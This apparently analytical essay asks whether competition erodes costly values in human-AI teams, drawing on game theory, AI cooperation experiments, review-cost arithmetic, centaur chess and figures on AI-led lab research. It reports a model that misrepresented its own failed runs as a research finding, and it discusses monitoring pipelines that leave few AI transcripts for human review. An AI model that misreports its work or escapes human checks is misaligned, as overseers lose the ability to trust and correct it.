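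Pure power-maximisers belong to the far future, if they ever exist. Companies come closest today, but shareholders want dividends and managers want holidays, so even a very aggressive firm doesn't put everything into growth. Carlsmith and Hanson both still see a steady pressure towards valuing growth for its own sake. This pressure could affect a hybrid long before any rival became a pure power-maximiser. The fund meant to help small firms is already at a disadvantage against one that reinvests slightly more of its income each year.

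It is also unclear how bad a world of power-maximisers would be. Carlsmith expects them to be highly intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. He is less hopeful about kindness, because powerful agents can cooperate with one another and still mistreat the weak. He compares such a world to nature, which some people admire and others find appalling. He thinks such a world could be bad enough that nobody should just let it happen.

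### Does being slower mean losing?

When an audience member suggested that these failures might hurt bad agents as much as good ones, Carlsmith conceded that his argument has an unfair advantage. To refute the assumption, he needs only one set of values that beats good ones, and he can choose it from every set imaginable. A hybrid has to keep up only with the rivals it actually meets, and they may have scruples or fragile people to protect. This is most reassuring about competition from power-maximisers and less so about limits on how a hybrid pursues its goals, since one that insists on human review can fall behind an ordinary competitor that does not.

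Another reply is that a faster rival may be unable to take what a slower one already holds. A commenter on the talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence will be easier than attack in space. Star systems are far apart and hard to reach, so whoever settles one first could protect it with a small part of its resources. On this view, letting power-maximisers do as they liked would reduce the future's expected value by only about 20 per cent. The commenter who makes this argument about distance also concedes that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, and that much depends on whether anyone could set off a destructive chain reaction, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. According to a separate comment, even an agent with few resources might be able to trigger it. Carlsmith is surprised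 by how confidently people predict the course of wars in space.

*Should we expect the future to be good* extends this doubt to optimism about the future in general. It responds to Christiano's earlier argument that people's values will shape the generations they create. The paper objects that the outcome depends on a huge number of interacting factors, many unknown, so there is no principled way to put a precise probability on a good future.

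A civilisation that falls slightly behind in the race for new galaxies can keep the ones it has if they are easy to defend. Easy defence would do little for the bank, because its existing customers can leave as soon as a rival offers them a better rate.

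## The case that competition rewards honesty and cooperation

Customers who would leave the bank for a better rate would also leave if it cheated them. If that threat is strong enough, the cost *c* of honesty in the model of keepers and droppers is negative, and competition favours honesty. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that a similar process produced human values.

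### Values that competition produced

Millidge points out that humans emerged from exactly the kind of harsh competition that Alexander fears, and did so with friendship, curiosity and kindness. He concludes that these traits helped their holders. People who form a group beat people who fight one another, so affection and loyalty were useful. Anger and envy were useful too, because they moved people to punish cheats and resist anyone growing too powerful. Duty, honour and justice came later, as abstract ideas that societies taught each generation to keep cooperation going. Millidge adds that liberalism let people with different beliefs work together, and that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Carlsmith's warning that liberal democracies have a short record applies here too.

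Millidge also doubts that competition makes everyone alike. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet they are very diverse. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type loses its advantage as it becomes common, because other species adapt to counter it and types with different strategies gain. Lending might work the same way. If nine lenders in ten answer within seconds, they will all misread firms with unusual accounts, and a team that phones applicants could survive by serving those firms. But this effect protects whichever minority strategy is profitable, and that may not be the decent one.

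He also disagrees with Alexander's claim that slack protects values. He thinks agents with slack mostly drift at random, often towards things they do not value themselves.

### What cooperation depends on

Millidge argues that cooperation evolves only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that the weak can unite against the strong. Even the strongest agent has to worry about coalitions unless it is stronger than all its rivals together. Agents also need something to gain from trade. People want many things, so they can usually find a bargain, but an AI that cares only about paperclips has little to offer one that cares only about staplers.

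Somebody must also catch and punish cheats, and agents must be able to communicate and remember how others behaved. Finally, the agents' computing power must be limited. They need a rule of thumb like "do not steal" only because they cannot work out, case by case, when a theft would go unpunished.

AI could strengthen some of these conditions. AI systems might exchange their internal states directly, remember a betrayal for decades and inspect one another for signs of deceit. But AI could also weaken other conditions, since one system might become far more powerful than the rest, and abundant computing power might make rules of thumb unnecessary. Millidge thinks such AIs might never betray anyone, yet would have no values in the moral philosopher's sense, because they would only keep calculating when betrayal would benefit them.

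### When keeping a promise pays

The prisoner's dilemma shows why memory matters. Two firms each choose whether to honour a deal or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both honour it and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cheating earns a firm more points whatever the other does, so two selfish firms that meet once both cheat and get 1, although both could have had 3 by honouring the deal.

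Now suppose the two firms meet repeatedly, and each honours its deals until the other cheats, then cheats forever. Let *w* be the weight a firm gives the next round relative to the present one. This weight reflects both the chance of a next round and any preference for getting money sooner. Honouring every deal is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating now brings 5 and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honouring is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, or *w* ≥ 0.5. At a weight of 0.7, honesty is worth 10 and cheating about 7.3. At 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

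Reaching the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two firms that expect each other to cheat have no reason to stop cheating. Under permanent retaliation, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Millidge prefers forgiving tit-for-tat, in which partners answer cheating with cheating but can return to cooperating. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), AI models played a game with these payoffs. They could send messages and did not know when the game would end, and they cooperated about 89 to 95 per cent of the time through the fifteenth round.

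### Partners who can change their names

Fast trading should by itself help cooperation. If two AI agents trade every second, the next round is worth almost as much as this one, so *w* is close to 1. Anonymity has the opposite effect, because a cheat who can't be identified may escape the retaliation that the calculation assumes.

Suppose instead that a cheat's record follows it with probability *r*, and that otherwise new partners treat it as honest. Cheating once gains 2 now and, if the record follows, loses 2 in every later round. The expected loss is 2*rw*/(1 − *w*), which exceeds the gain only if the weight *w* is above 1/(1 + *r*). If the record follows half the time, this threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it follows one time in ten, the threshold is 0.91, and if it never follows, no weight below 1 is enough. Speed can make this worse, since an agent may cheat thousands of partners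 before news of the first case spreads.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can take what customers have entrusted to it and start again under a new name. A good reputation gives the agent more future business to lose, but also more to steal today. If new identities are easy to obtain, reputation alone may not keep the agent honest. Requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats would help, but would also raise costs for honest agents.

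Early markets for AI agents suggest how low *r* can be. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a system of public registries that lets AI agents record identities and reviews on blockchains. By May 2026 it had more than 170,000 registered agents on three chains. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six cents. Depending on the chain, the researchers flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers as part of coordinated fakery. Most of the registered agents were placeholders, so this is weak evidence about how serious businesses will trade, but it shows that a public record of behaviour can be nearly worthless.

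In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether selection favours cooperation. They told six AI models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, under different rules. To simulate selection, they gave models that scored well a growing share of the population. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone cheats and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

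| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting only | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated meetings with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator may act for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Players may agree binding payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed the more cooperative models when models met only once, but under the other rules in the table it removed models that cooperated badly. This is good evidence for Millidge's claim that the conditions determine the outcome.

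Reputation was much less effective. When partners changed every round and models could see how their new partner had behaved, payoffs reached only 0.23 to 0.32, and the models shown more of the history got the lower figure. *The Memory Curse* (2026) likewise reports that longer recall can erode cooperation among AI agents.

The condition about limited computation also has some support. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas, while o1, which reasons before answering, cooperated in 16. In a repeated game with a shared pot, groups of four o1s earned 740 points on average, while groups of four GPT-4os earned 3,932. In mixed groups, however, o1 earned more by free-riding on the others' contributions. These models are now old, and the newer ones that Tewolde and colleagues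 tested did not cooperate in single-round games even when they answered without reasoning. Calculation can also favour cooperation, since the newer models mostly justified their choices by self-interest when the rules rewarded cooperation.

### Advisers that compete for a client

The AI in a human-AI hybrid often comes from a company with its own aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) asks whether competition between such companies can protect a user even if none of them serves that user faithfully. Its example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug manufacturers. Each system's goals include both helping patients get better and selling its sponsor's drug.

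Suppose drug A would do a patient 6 units of good and drug B would do 8, and each company values a sale of its own drug at 4. Company A's system then values drug A at 10 and drug B at 8, so it prefers the worse drug. Company B's system values them at 6 and 12. The averages are 8 and 10, each 2 more than the benefit to the patient. The biases cancel because each drug has one maker and both makers compete for the doctor. In general, some weighted mix of the systems' aims must reproduce the user's aims.

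If a mix of the companies' preferences matches the doctor's to within an error ε, and she chooses the system that serves her best, competition gives her at least what a perfectly faithful system would, minus 2ε. If she were doing worse than that, any company could win her over by offering the faithful system. If none wants to, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one the faithful system would produce. Because her preferences are close to a mix of theirs, she can then be at most 2ε worse off than with the faithful system, which contradicts the assumption.

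The researchers tested whether such a mix is likely to exist by having a model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using 100 variations of a prompt. The best weighted mix had about 52 per cent less error than the best single variant. With film ratings, where the target was the average opinion of real viewers, the reduction was 71 to 75 per cent. They fitted the weights using known answers, so the test shows that good mixes exist but not whether a market would find them. In simulated markets with up to six providers, the user did at least as well as the theory predicted, and usually did considerably better when a second provider joined the first.

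Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a user who is unrealistically good at judging and using AI systems. Their result also requires providers to have different biases. If every provider profits from keeping users hooked, as might happen with models trained to win audiences, no mix of providers removes that bias. In a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues extend the result to many users with different aims. The guarantee holds if providers tailor their systems to each user, but it can fail if each provider offers everyone the same anonymous model.

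The result protects whoever chooses the AI. A bank could use rivalry between suppliers to get a voice agent that faithfully gives refused applicants a fair hearing, but it could also use that rivalry to get one that refuses people quickly. Competition among suppliers may therefore help a hybrid act on its values, but competition in the hybrid's own market still determines whether it can afford to.

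### Choosing between human and AI partners

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 975 participants, on whether people reward good partners. In each round, a selector put a question to two candidates, then either kept 10 points or entrusted them to one of the candidates. The experimenters tripled any entrusted points, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. In mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running GPT-4o. Players were anonymous and pairings kept changing, so nobody could build a personal reputation.

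In the first experiment's mixed groups, bots returned 19.1 points on average and humans 11.4. Selectors who did not know which candidates were bots still chose humans 45 per cent of the time and bots 41 per cent. They credited humans with some of the bots' generosity and blamed bots for some of the humans' lack of it.

The second experiment labelled the bots for some groups. Selectors in those groups were wary of bots at first, choosing them 36 per cent of the time and humans 53 per cent in the first two rounds. Once the labels had let selectors see that the generosity came from bots, they favoured them, choosing bots 54 per cent of the time and humans 39 per cent in the second half of the game.

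The human candidates returned less rather than becoming more generous. This made up for being chosen less often, although in a longer version of the game their earnings eventually fell. A human who returned more would have paid the whole cost of improving the reputation of all humans. A lender that treats applicants well has the same problem if the public judges all lenders together.

The bots' generosity came from their training, and they could not learn during the game. The experiments therefore show that competition can reward existing generosity, but not that it creates any. Competition seems to have made the human players less generous.

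### Cooperation without care

Some of Millidge's critics object that cooperating out of self-interest is different from caring. A friend and a strategic partner may behave identically for years, but only the friend will still help someone who has nothing left to offer. In the repeated game, a firm that weights the future at 0.7 honours every deal. If it learns that it will soon leave the market, the weight drops and it cheats, although its character has not changed.

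By this standard, a bank that phones refused applicants only because the calls bring in business never held the costly value. It behaves well while the incentive lasts, which matters to the applicants, but competition has preserved only the conduct, not a commitment to it. Experiments on markets and morals address the separate question of whether trading also changes people's motives.

Cooperation among the strong also need not extend to the weak. One critic points out that humans cooperate well with one another but have treated other species badly. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that an AI that does not care about people will give up resources to them only if it needs what they supply or they can harm it. If people cannot harm the AI and it would lose 30 per cent of its output without them, it will give up at most 30 per cent of its resources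 to keep them. Competition between AIs for human partners can raise the human share to that limit but no further, and the limit falls to zero as the AIs stop needing people. Likewise, most of the American horse and mule population disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do the animals' work.

Selection would also work against AIs that care, as it does against keepers. Mohseni calculates that care survives only if the expected penalty for uncaring AIs is at least as large as the share that caring ones give up. If caring AIs leave people 10 per cent of their resources and monitors catch half of the uncaring ones, the penalty must take at least 20 per cent of an offender's resources. Mohseni assumes that AI will come to depend less on people, and grants that an AI that doesn't need them might leave them alone.

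Refused loan applicants already have little to bargain with beyond complaining or taking their future business elsewhere.

Millidge accepts much of this. He claims only that competition can produce goodness and that it did in human evolution, not that it does so systematically. He thinks cooperation may be a common outcome among AIs, but it need not include humans or reflect the values people now think good. He admits that he has no good answer to what people should do in a world of many competing AIs. He tentatively suggests aligning as many of them as possible, so that they can unite against the dangerous ones, and connecting human brains more closely to AI. He also worries that AIs that cooperate well enough might merge into one dominant mind. That would end the rough equality that made cooperation worthwhile, and he doubts that anything could reverse the merger.

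## Whether the human stays in the team

In Mohseni's model, an uncaring AI gives people less as it comes to need them less, so what they get depends heavily on how long they remain useful. Their usefulness also matters inside every hybrid, because if competition pushes the human out, that person's values survive only where someone has built them into the AI or written them into the rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out. Others reply that teams get better results when a person stays in control, so a firm that removes its people will do worse. Both sides could be right at different times, since a person who improves an AI's work this year may only slow it down in three years.

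### The price of nine minutes

If an AI takes nine hours to do a task and a person then spends nine minutes checking the result, the check adds less than 2 per cent to the time. If a newer AI does the same task in one minute, the same nine-minute check takes up 90 per cent of the total time.

If the AI needs *m* minutes and the review *r* minutes, review takes *r*/(*m* + *r*) of the total time. A rival that skips review finishes (*m* + *r*)/*m* tasks in the time a team that reviews finishes one. Two rows of the table use speeds from OpenAI's simulations of a computer-use test, in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75 minutes per task and the later GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40.

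| AI's time per task | Share of total time spent on a nine-minute review | Tasks a rival without review finishes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1.6 per cent | 1.02 |
| 75 minutes | 11 per cent | 1.12 |
| 40 minutes | 18 per cent | 1.23 |
| 9 minutes | 50 per cent | 2 |
| 1 minute | 90 per cent | 10 |

The figures in the last column are for one reviewer who handles one task at a time. A firm can hire more, but it would need nine to keep up with an AI that finishes a task every minute. At a wage of £40 an hour, each check costs £6, which is 9 per cent of the total cost of a task if the computing costs £60 and 91 per cent if the computing costs 60p.

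Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, writes that AI made writing code so fast that reviewing and integrating it became the bottleneck. By Google's count, reported in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates three-quarters of the company's new code, which human developers then review. Humans are also the slower part of the process in trading, where firms have replaced traders with machines, and in military targeting when an officer must approve each target.

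Human review can pay for itself by catching mistakes. Suppose a check costs £6, an uncaught mistake costs £200, and the reviewer catches half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI gets one task in ten wrong, each check saves £10 on average. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, each check saves only £1, and a firm that cares only about profit will stop checking. Keeping the reviewer for another purpose, such as giving refused loan applicants a fair hearing, would then mean accepting a net cost of £5 per check.

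Checking only one task in ten would cut review to about 47 per cent of the total time with the one-minute AI. Sampling works well enough for finding faults in a scoring model, but it doesn't help the nine in ten applicants who don't get a call.

### Centaur chess, 1998 to 2017

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both men had help from a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in an ordinary rapid match a month before, but this time they drew 3–3. The computers had cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

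In 2005 the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament, open to people, computers and teams of both. Several grandmasters entered with computer help. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. They were unusually good at deciding which positions the computers should examine more deeply. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov concluded that weak players with a computer and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, as well as strong players with a computer and a worse process. Business writers adopted this as a model for office work.

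The human contribution then shrank as the engines improved. An engine playing without human help won a 2017 freestyle event, the Ultimate Challenge. That December, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest engines of the time, in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing the rest.

Chess ratings roughly show why human help stopped mattering. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect a score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game. The best humans are rated near 2,850 and the best engines near 3,600, although the two lists are not strictly comparable. With a gap of 750, the human would be expected to score about 1.3 points in a hundred games. A player that much weaker can rarely tell which of the engine's moves are mistakes, so overruling it usually does harm. In correspondence chess, where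 players may consult engines for days, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

### When a person makes the answer worse

Experiments on ordinary work, which is more varied than chess, have found a similar pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

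Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was more accurate alone. In one bird-identification task, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the combination 69 per cent. People who were good at the task seem to have known when to trust the AI, while those who were bad at it overruled the AI in the wrong places. If this holds generally, each improvement in AI increases the number of tasks that AI does better alone than with a human.

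The experiments are a limited guide to how well a team could work. In over 95 per cent of the combinations, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision. Hardly any divided the job so that the human and the AI each did the parts they were best at. Combinations also seemed to do better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions, though there were few studies of creative work. All of the AI systems tested are now old.

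*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, found that one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Harvard's D^3, a research institute, presents AI in this setting as a possible substitute for a human teammate. A firm that acted on the finding could cut its two-person teams to one person with AI and still truthfully say that every decision had a human in the loop, but that person would no longer have a colleague who might object.

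### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

Candelon and colleagues looked more closely at what humans do when they stay in the team. They gave 244 consultants the same business problem and access to OpenAI's GPT-4, with no instructions on how to work with it. The consultants had to recommend a brand and write a persuasive memo to the chief executive. The researchers identified three styles of work from nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI.

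About 60 per cent of the consultants were "cyborgs", who argued with the AI at every stage and left much of the method to it. Another 14 per cent were "centaurs", who kept control of both the aim and the method. The other 27 per cent were "self-automators", who handed over the whole job and accepted the results with few or no changes. Centaurs picked the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs both wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Some cyborgs followed recommended practice by asking the AI to check its own work, and believed it when it confidently defended a wrong answer.

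This is the best direct evidence that a firm gains by keeping a person in charge, but the consultants chose their own styles, so the centaurs may simply have been better analysts. There were also only about 34 centaurs, and GPT-4 was far weaker than the models of 2026. In an earlier experiment described by NAB Amplify, researchers deliberately gave consultants a task beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those who didn't. Caution is very useful on such tasks, but its advantage should shrink as they become rarer.

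A manager may also struggle to tell the styles apart. Candelon and colleagues point out that a self-automator who accepts a first draft and a cyborg who accepts the tenth can look identical in a firm's data. More than a quarter of these consultants delegated nearly everything even though they knew someone would evaluate their work. If a firm rewards speed, more of its staff may do the same, and its records would still show a person approving each decision.

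### What happens to the reviewer's skill

The styles also differed in what people learned. The centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business, the cyborgs became better at using AI while keeping up their own expertise, and the self-automators gained neither kind of skill. A study of Polish doctors suggests that people can also lose skills they already have, which is more serious than failing to learn new ones.

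Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

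The study compared different patients at different times and did not assign them at random, so other factors, such as the doctors being busier in the later period, may explain part of the drop. But the drop was large and appeared within months.

If the finding is right, using an AI can make the person who checks it less useful. A reviewer who catches fewer mistakes is harder to justify at £6 a time, so the firm relies on the AI more, and the reviewer gets even less practice. Kellogg, one of Candelon's co-authors, tells MIT Sloan that leaders should set up work so that staff keep building skill as they use AI. The article suggests default questions that make people think before they consult the AI. These questions might help a reviewer stay skilled, but they add minutes to a task that rivals are trying to shorten.

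### The human share of work at AI laboratories

AI developers are a good place to look for evidence of whether humans will stay in the team, because they have the strongest models and compete hard with one another. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to track how much of the work of AI development is done by AI. The company estimates that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

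The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude at least collaborated in over 90 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, but did none of it fully autonomously. The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation, so the estimate depends on Claude models' judgement of Claude's own work.

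IT之家 also reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. At nine minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take 15,000 hours a week, the working time of 375 people, while reading 50 takes seven and a half hours. Human reviewers still judge the cases that software selects as the worst.

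Google DeepMind's figures show that people are still involved in its coding, but they don't measure how much work those people do. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI completed 91.3 per cent of the laboratory's code changes as of September, yet 88.1 per cent of requests to merge code still needed people to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite parts. The other 11.9 per cent took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. An engineer who typed three short prompts therefore counts the same as one who rewrote the core of a program, so the work people put into each change could have fallen steeply without lowering the 88.1 per cent. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributes much of the laboratory's recent progress to AI's help in building its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google will nonetheless never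 fully drop human oversight. Google could keep that promise with only a handful of overseers.

METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI has sped up the company's progress mainly by helping researchers, and cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

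The research group Epoch AI has tried to replace its own staff. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded models on the group's regular work by the standards it applies to employees. The best two met 65 per cent of the requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, one model set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the AI systems it was testing.

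A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

People stay in the team even under heavy competition, but largely because the AI still fails without them. We can infer little from this about what their employers will do once it stops failing. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their test because a model usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The researchers expect people to hand over other tasks as AI reaches the same standard.

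### Who supplies the goal

Chess may be a poor guide here because its rules fix a single goal in advance. Cramton and Stephen did not have to choose a goal for their computers, but people who use AI at work usually do. An AI cannot work out from its skill at lending alone whether a bank should care about the people it refuses. On this view, chess shows that human labour can become worthless, but it does not show that human aims will.

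Current practice gives the argument some support. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. LeadDev reports that a Google study of 15 million AI interactions also found that use was mostly collaborative and seldom automated a task from end to end.

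However, a human can supply a goal in very little time. An owner might tell an AI once a year to make money within the law, and no longer do the nine-minute check. The yearly instruction may be enough to keep an aim such as giving grants out of the profits, but it is probably not enough to keep a habit such as hearing refused applicants.

People also work out what they want partly by doing the work. A loan officer may discover only on the phone that the bank's rules treat seasonal businesses unfairly, and an officer who never phones anyone would not know to object. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a DeepMind engineer named Schillings expects the next constraint in software to be specification, which means saying what a program should do and recognising whether the result fits the problem. He sees a lasting role for people there. Candelon and colleagues found that the consultants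 who let the AI choose what to do also gave up control of how to do it.

AI is getting better at some of the choices that people have kept for themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a choice of means, since someone else has decided what the research is for, but a long series of such choices can determine what a project becomes.

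A market also has its own measure of success, which is profit. A bank's owners can choose any goal, but if rivals take its customers, only goals compatible with profit will survive. To that extent, business is more like chess than the objection implies, and the resemblance is closer when the bank has less slack.

Ordinary chess tournaments have kept their human players by banning engines. The world championship still draws a large audience, although a phone can beat anyone in it, because spectators want to watch people play. Loan officers can't rely on spectators, so to stay in the team they would need customers who care whether a person decides, or a rule requiring both the bank and its competitors to keep a person involved.

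## What studies of firms and markets show about competition and conduct

Long before firms used AI, economists studied how many customers will pay for decent treatment and how long a firm can last if they won't. Some measured how quickly markets remove firms with high costs. Others asked whether competition makes the surviving firms behave worse. Hardly any of this work involves AI, but most hybrids are firms or work inside them, and they compete for the same customers.

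### Survival of the profitable

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so anyone who knows which one can predict where cars will still be moving, even though none of the drivers planned well. Alchian thought markets worked similarly. Nobody can be sure beforehand which way of running a business will be profitable, but firms that make a profit survive, even if it isn't the largest profit possible. Others copy them, and the rest run out of money.

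Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion than Alchian in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that a firm that does not act roughly as if it were maximising profit will lose resources, and can last only if somebody keeps supplying more from outside. By this argument, a bank that phones refused applicants even though the calls lose money needs outside funding to survive, while on Alchian's account it only needs to stay in profit overall.

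Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that this works only if firms behave consistently and the profitable ones reinvest. The selection model makes the same assumptions. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which Winter wrote with Richard Nelson, describes firms as bundles of routines that play the role of genes and that managers mostly leave alone. In one of Nelson and Winter's simulations, firms look for better techniques only when their return on capital falls below a target. A bank might therefore hold hearings for years because nobody has asked what they cost, then drop them after its first bad quarter.

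The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted that organisations could change readily. In papers published in 1977 and 1984, they argued that customers and investors favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability requires fixed procedures, which are hard to alter. An old organisation that tries to change its core, including its stated goals, runs many of the risks of a new one. Hannan and Freeman therefore expected industries to change mainly as new organisations replaced old ones. If they are right, competition removes values mostly by eliminating the firms that hold them, and a firm's rigidity protects its values for as long as the firm lasts.

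### Productivity gaps and slack

A great deal of inefficiency persists in markets. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one. The gaps also last, with a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 between a plant's productivity in one year and the next. At 0.7, a plant that is ahead of its industry keeps about half its lead after two years and a sixth after five.

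If a plant can stay open while making half as much as its best rival, a value that costs 2 per cent is unlikely to put a firm out of business soon. But the weakest plants have no slack left, and one more cost might close them. The strongest plants have slack, though their owners may prefer to spend it on growth.

Gaps this wide also make selection noisy. In any one year, the firms that grow will mostly be those that were efficient or popular, whether or not they kept a slightly costly value. Over decades, a steady cost should still affect which firms grow, if there are enough firms. A reader commenting on Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* points out that chance can outweigh differences in quality when a population is small, and many markets contain only a handful of large firms.

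Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied American plants that made nearly uniform goods, such as concrete, white bread and block ice, to separate how much a plant produced from the price it charged. More profitable plants were more likely to survive, and demand for a plant's product mattered more to its survival than its efficiency did. A less efficient firm can therefore survive if buyers want what it sells. The phone hearings reduce the number of decisions each loan officer makes, but the bank can afford them if enough people will pay a little more to borrow from a lender that holds them.

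A value can also cover its own cost by making workers more productive. Ergen and Kohl (2020), in *Rival views of economic competition*, recount Karl Polanyi's description of Robert Owen's mills at New Lanark, where workers had shorter hours and much better living conditions. Polanyi thought the profits came mainly from the high productivity of rested, well-organised workers. By the definition used here, Owen's decency was a costly value only to the extent that it cost more than the extra output earned.

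### Why a willing owner gives in

Ergen and Kohl note that most respondents to the World Values Survey call competition good rather than harmful. Yet people have argued about its morality for some 300 years, partly over facts. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. His examples are child labour, corruption, high executive pay, manipulated company earnings and the commercial activities of universities.

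Shleifer assumes that business owners value ethical conduct and, as with most things they value, spend more on it when they are richer. If one shoe factory hires children and cuts its prices, its competitors must lower theirs too, and their profits fall. Their owners, though no greedier than before, then have less money to spend on ethical conduct, so some hire children and others close.

Competition could make the imaginary bank team's hearings much harder to afford. The hearings take 200 hours a month, which costs £96,000 a year at £40 an hour. If the team makes £1 million a year before paying for them, they take less than a tenth of its profit. If a rival's lower rates cut that profit to £150,000, they take nearly two-thirds.

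Competition spreads some kinds of misconduct more than others. Shleifer distinguishes bribes that reduce what a firm owes in tax from bribes that an official demands on top of the normal fee. A bribe that reduces tax cuts the firm's costs, so rivals have to match it, and neither the firm nor the official has a reason to tell the police because both gain. A bribe on top of the fee raises the firm's costs, which gives it a reason to complain.

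Shleifer doubts that most remedies will work. Protesters can get a company like Nike to change, because it earns extra profit from its brand, but they have little effect on a subcontractor that barely breaks even. Customers may turn against child labour eventually, though a factory that refuses to hire children may not survive until they do. He expects regulators to struggle too, especially where the state is weak.

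Even so, he thinks competition improves conduct in the long run because it makes societies richer. Richer people pay more for ethical conduct, as customers and through better law enforcement, and their moral views tend to become less tribal. His argument depends on most people sharing in the new wealth, which may not happen if AI cuts their earnings, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

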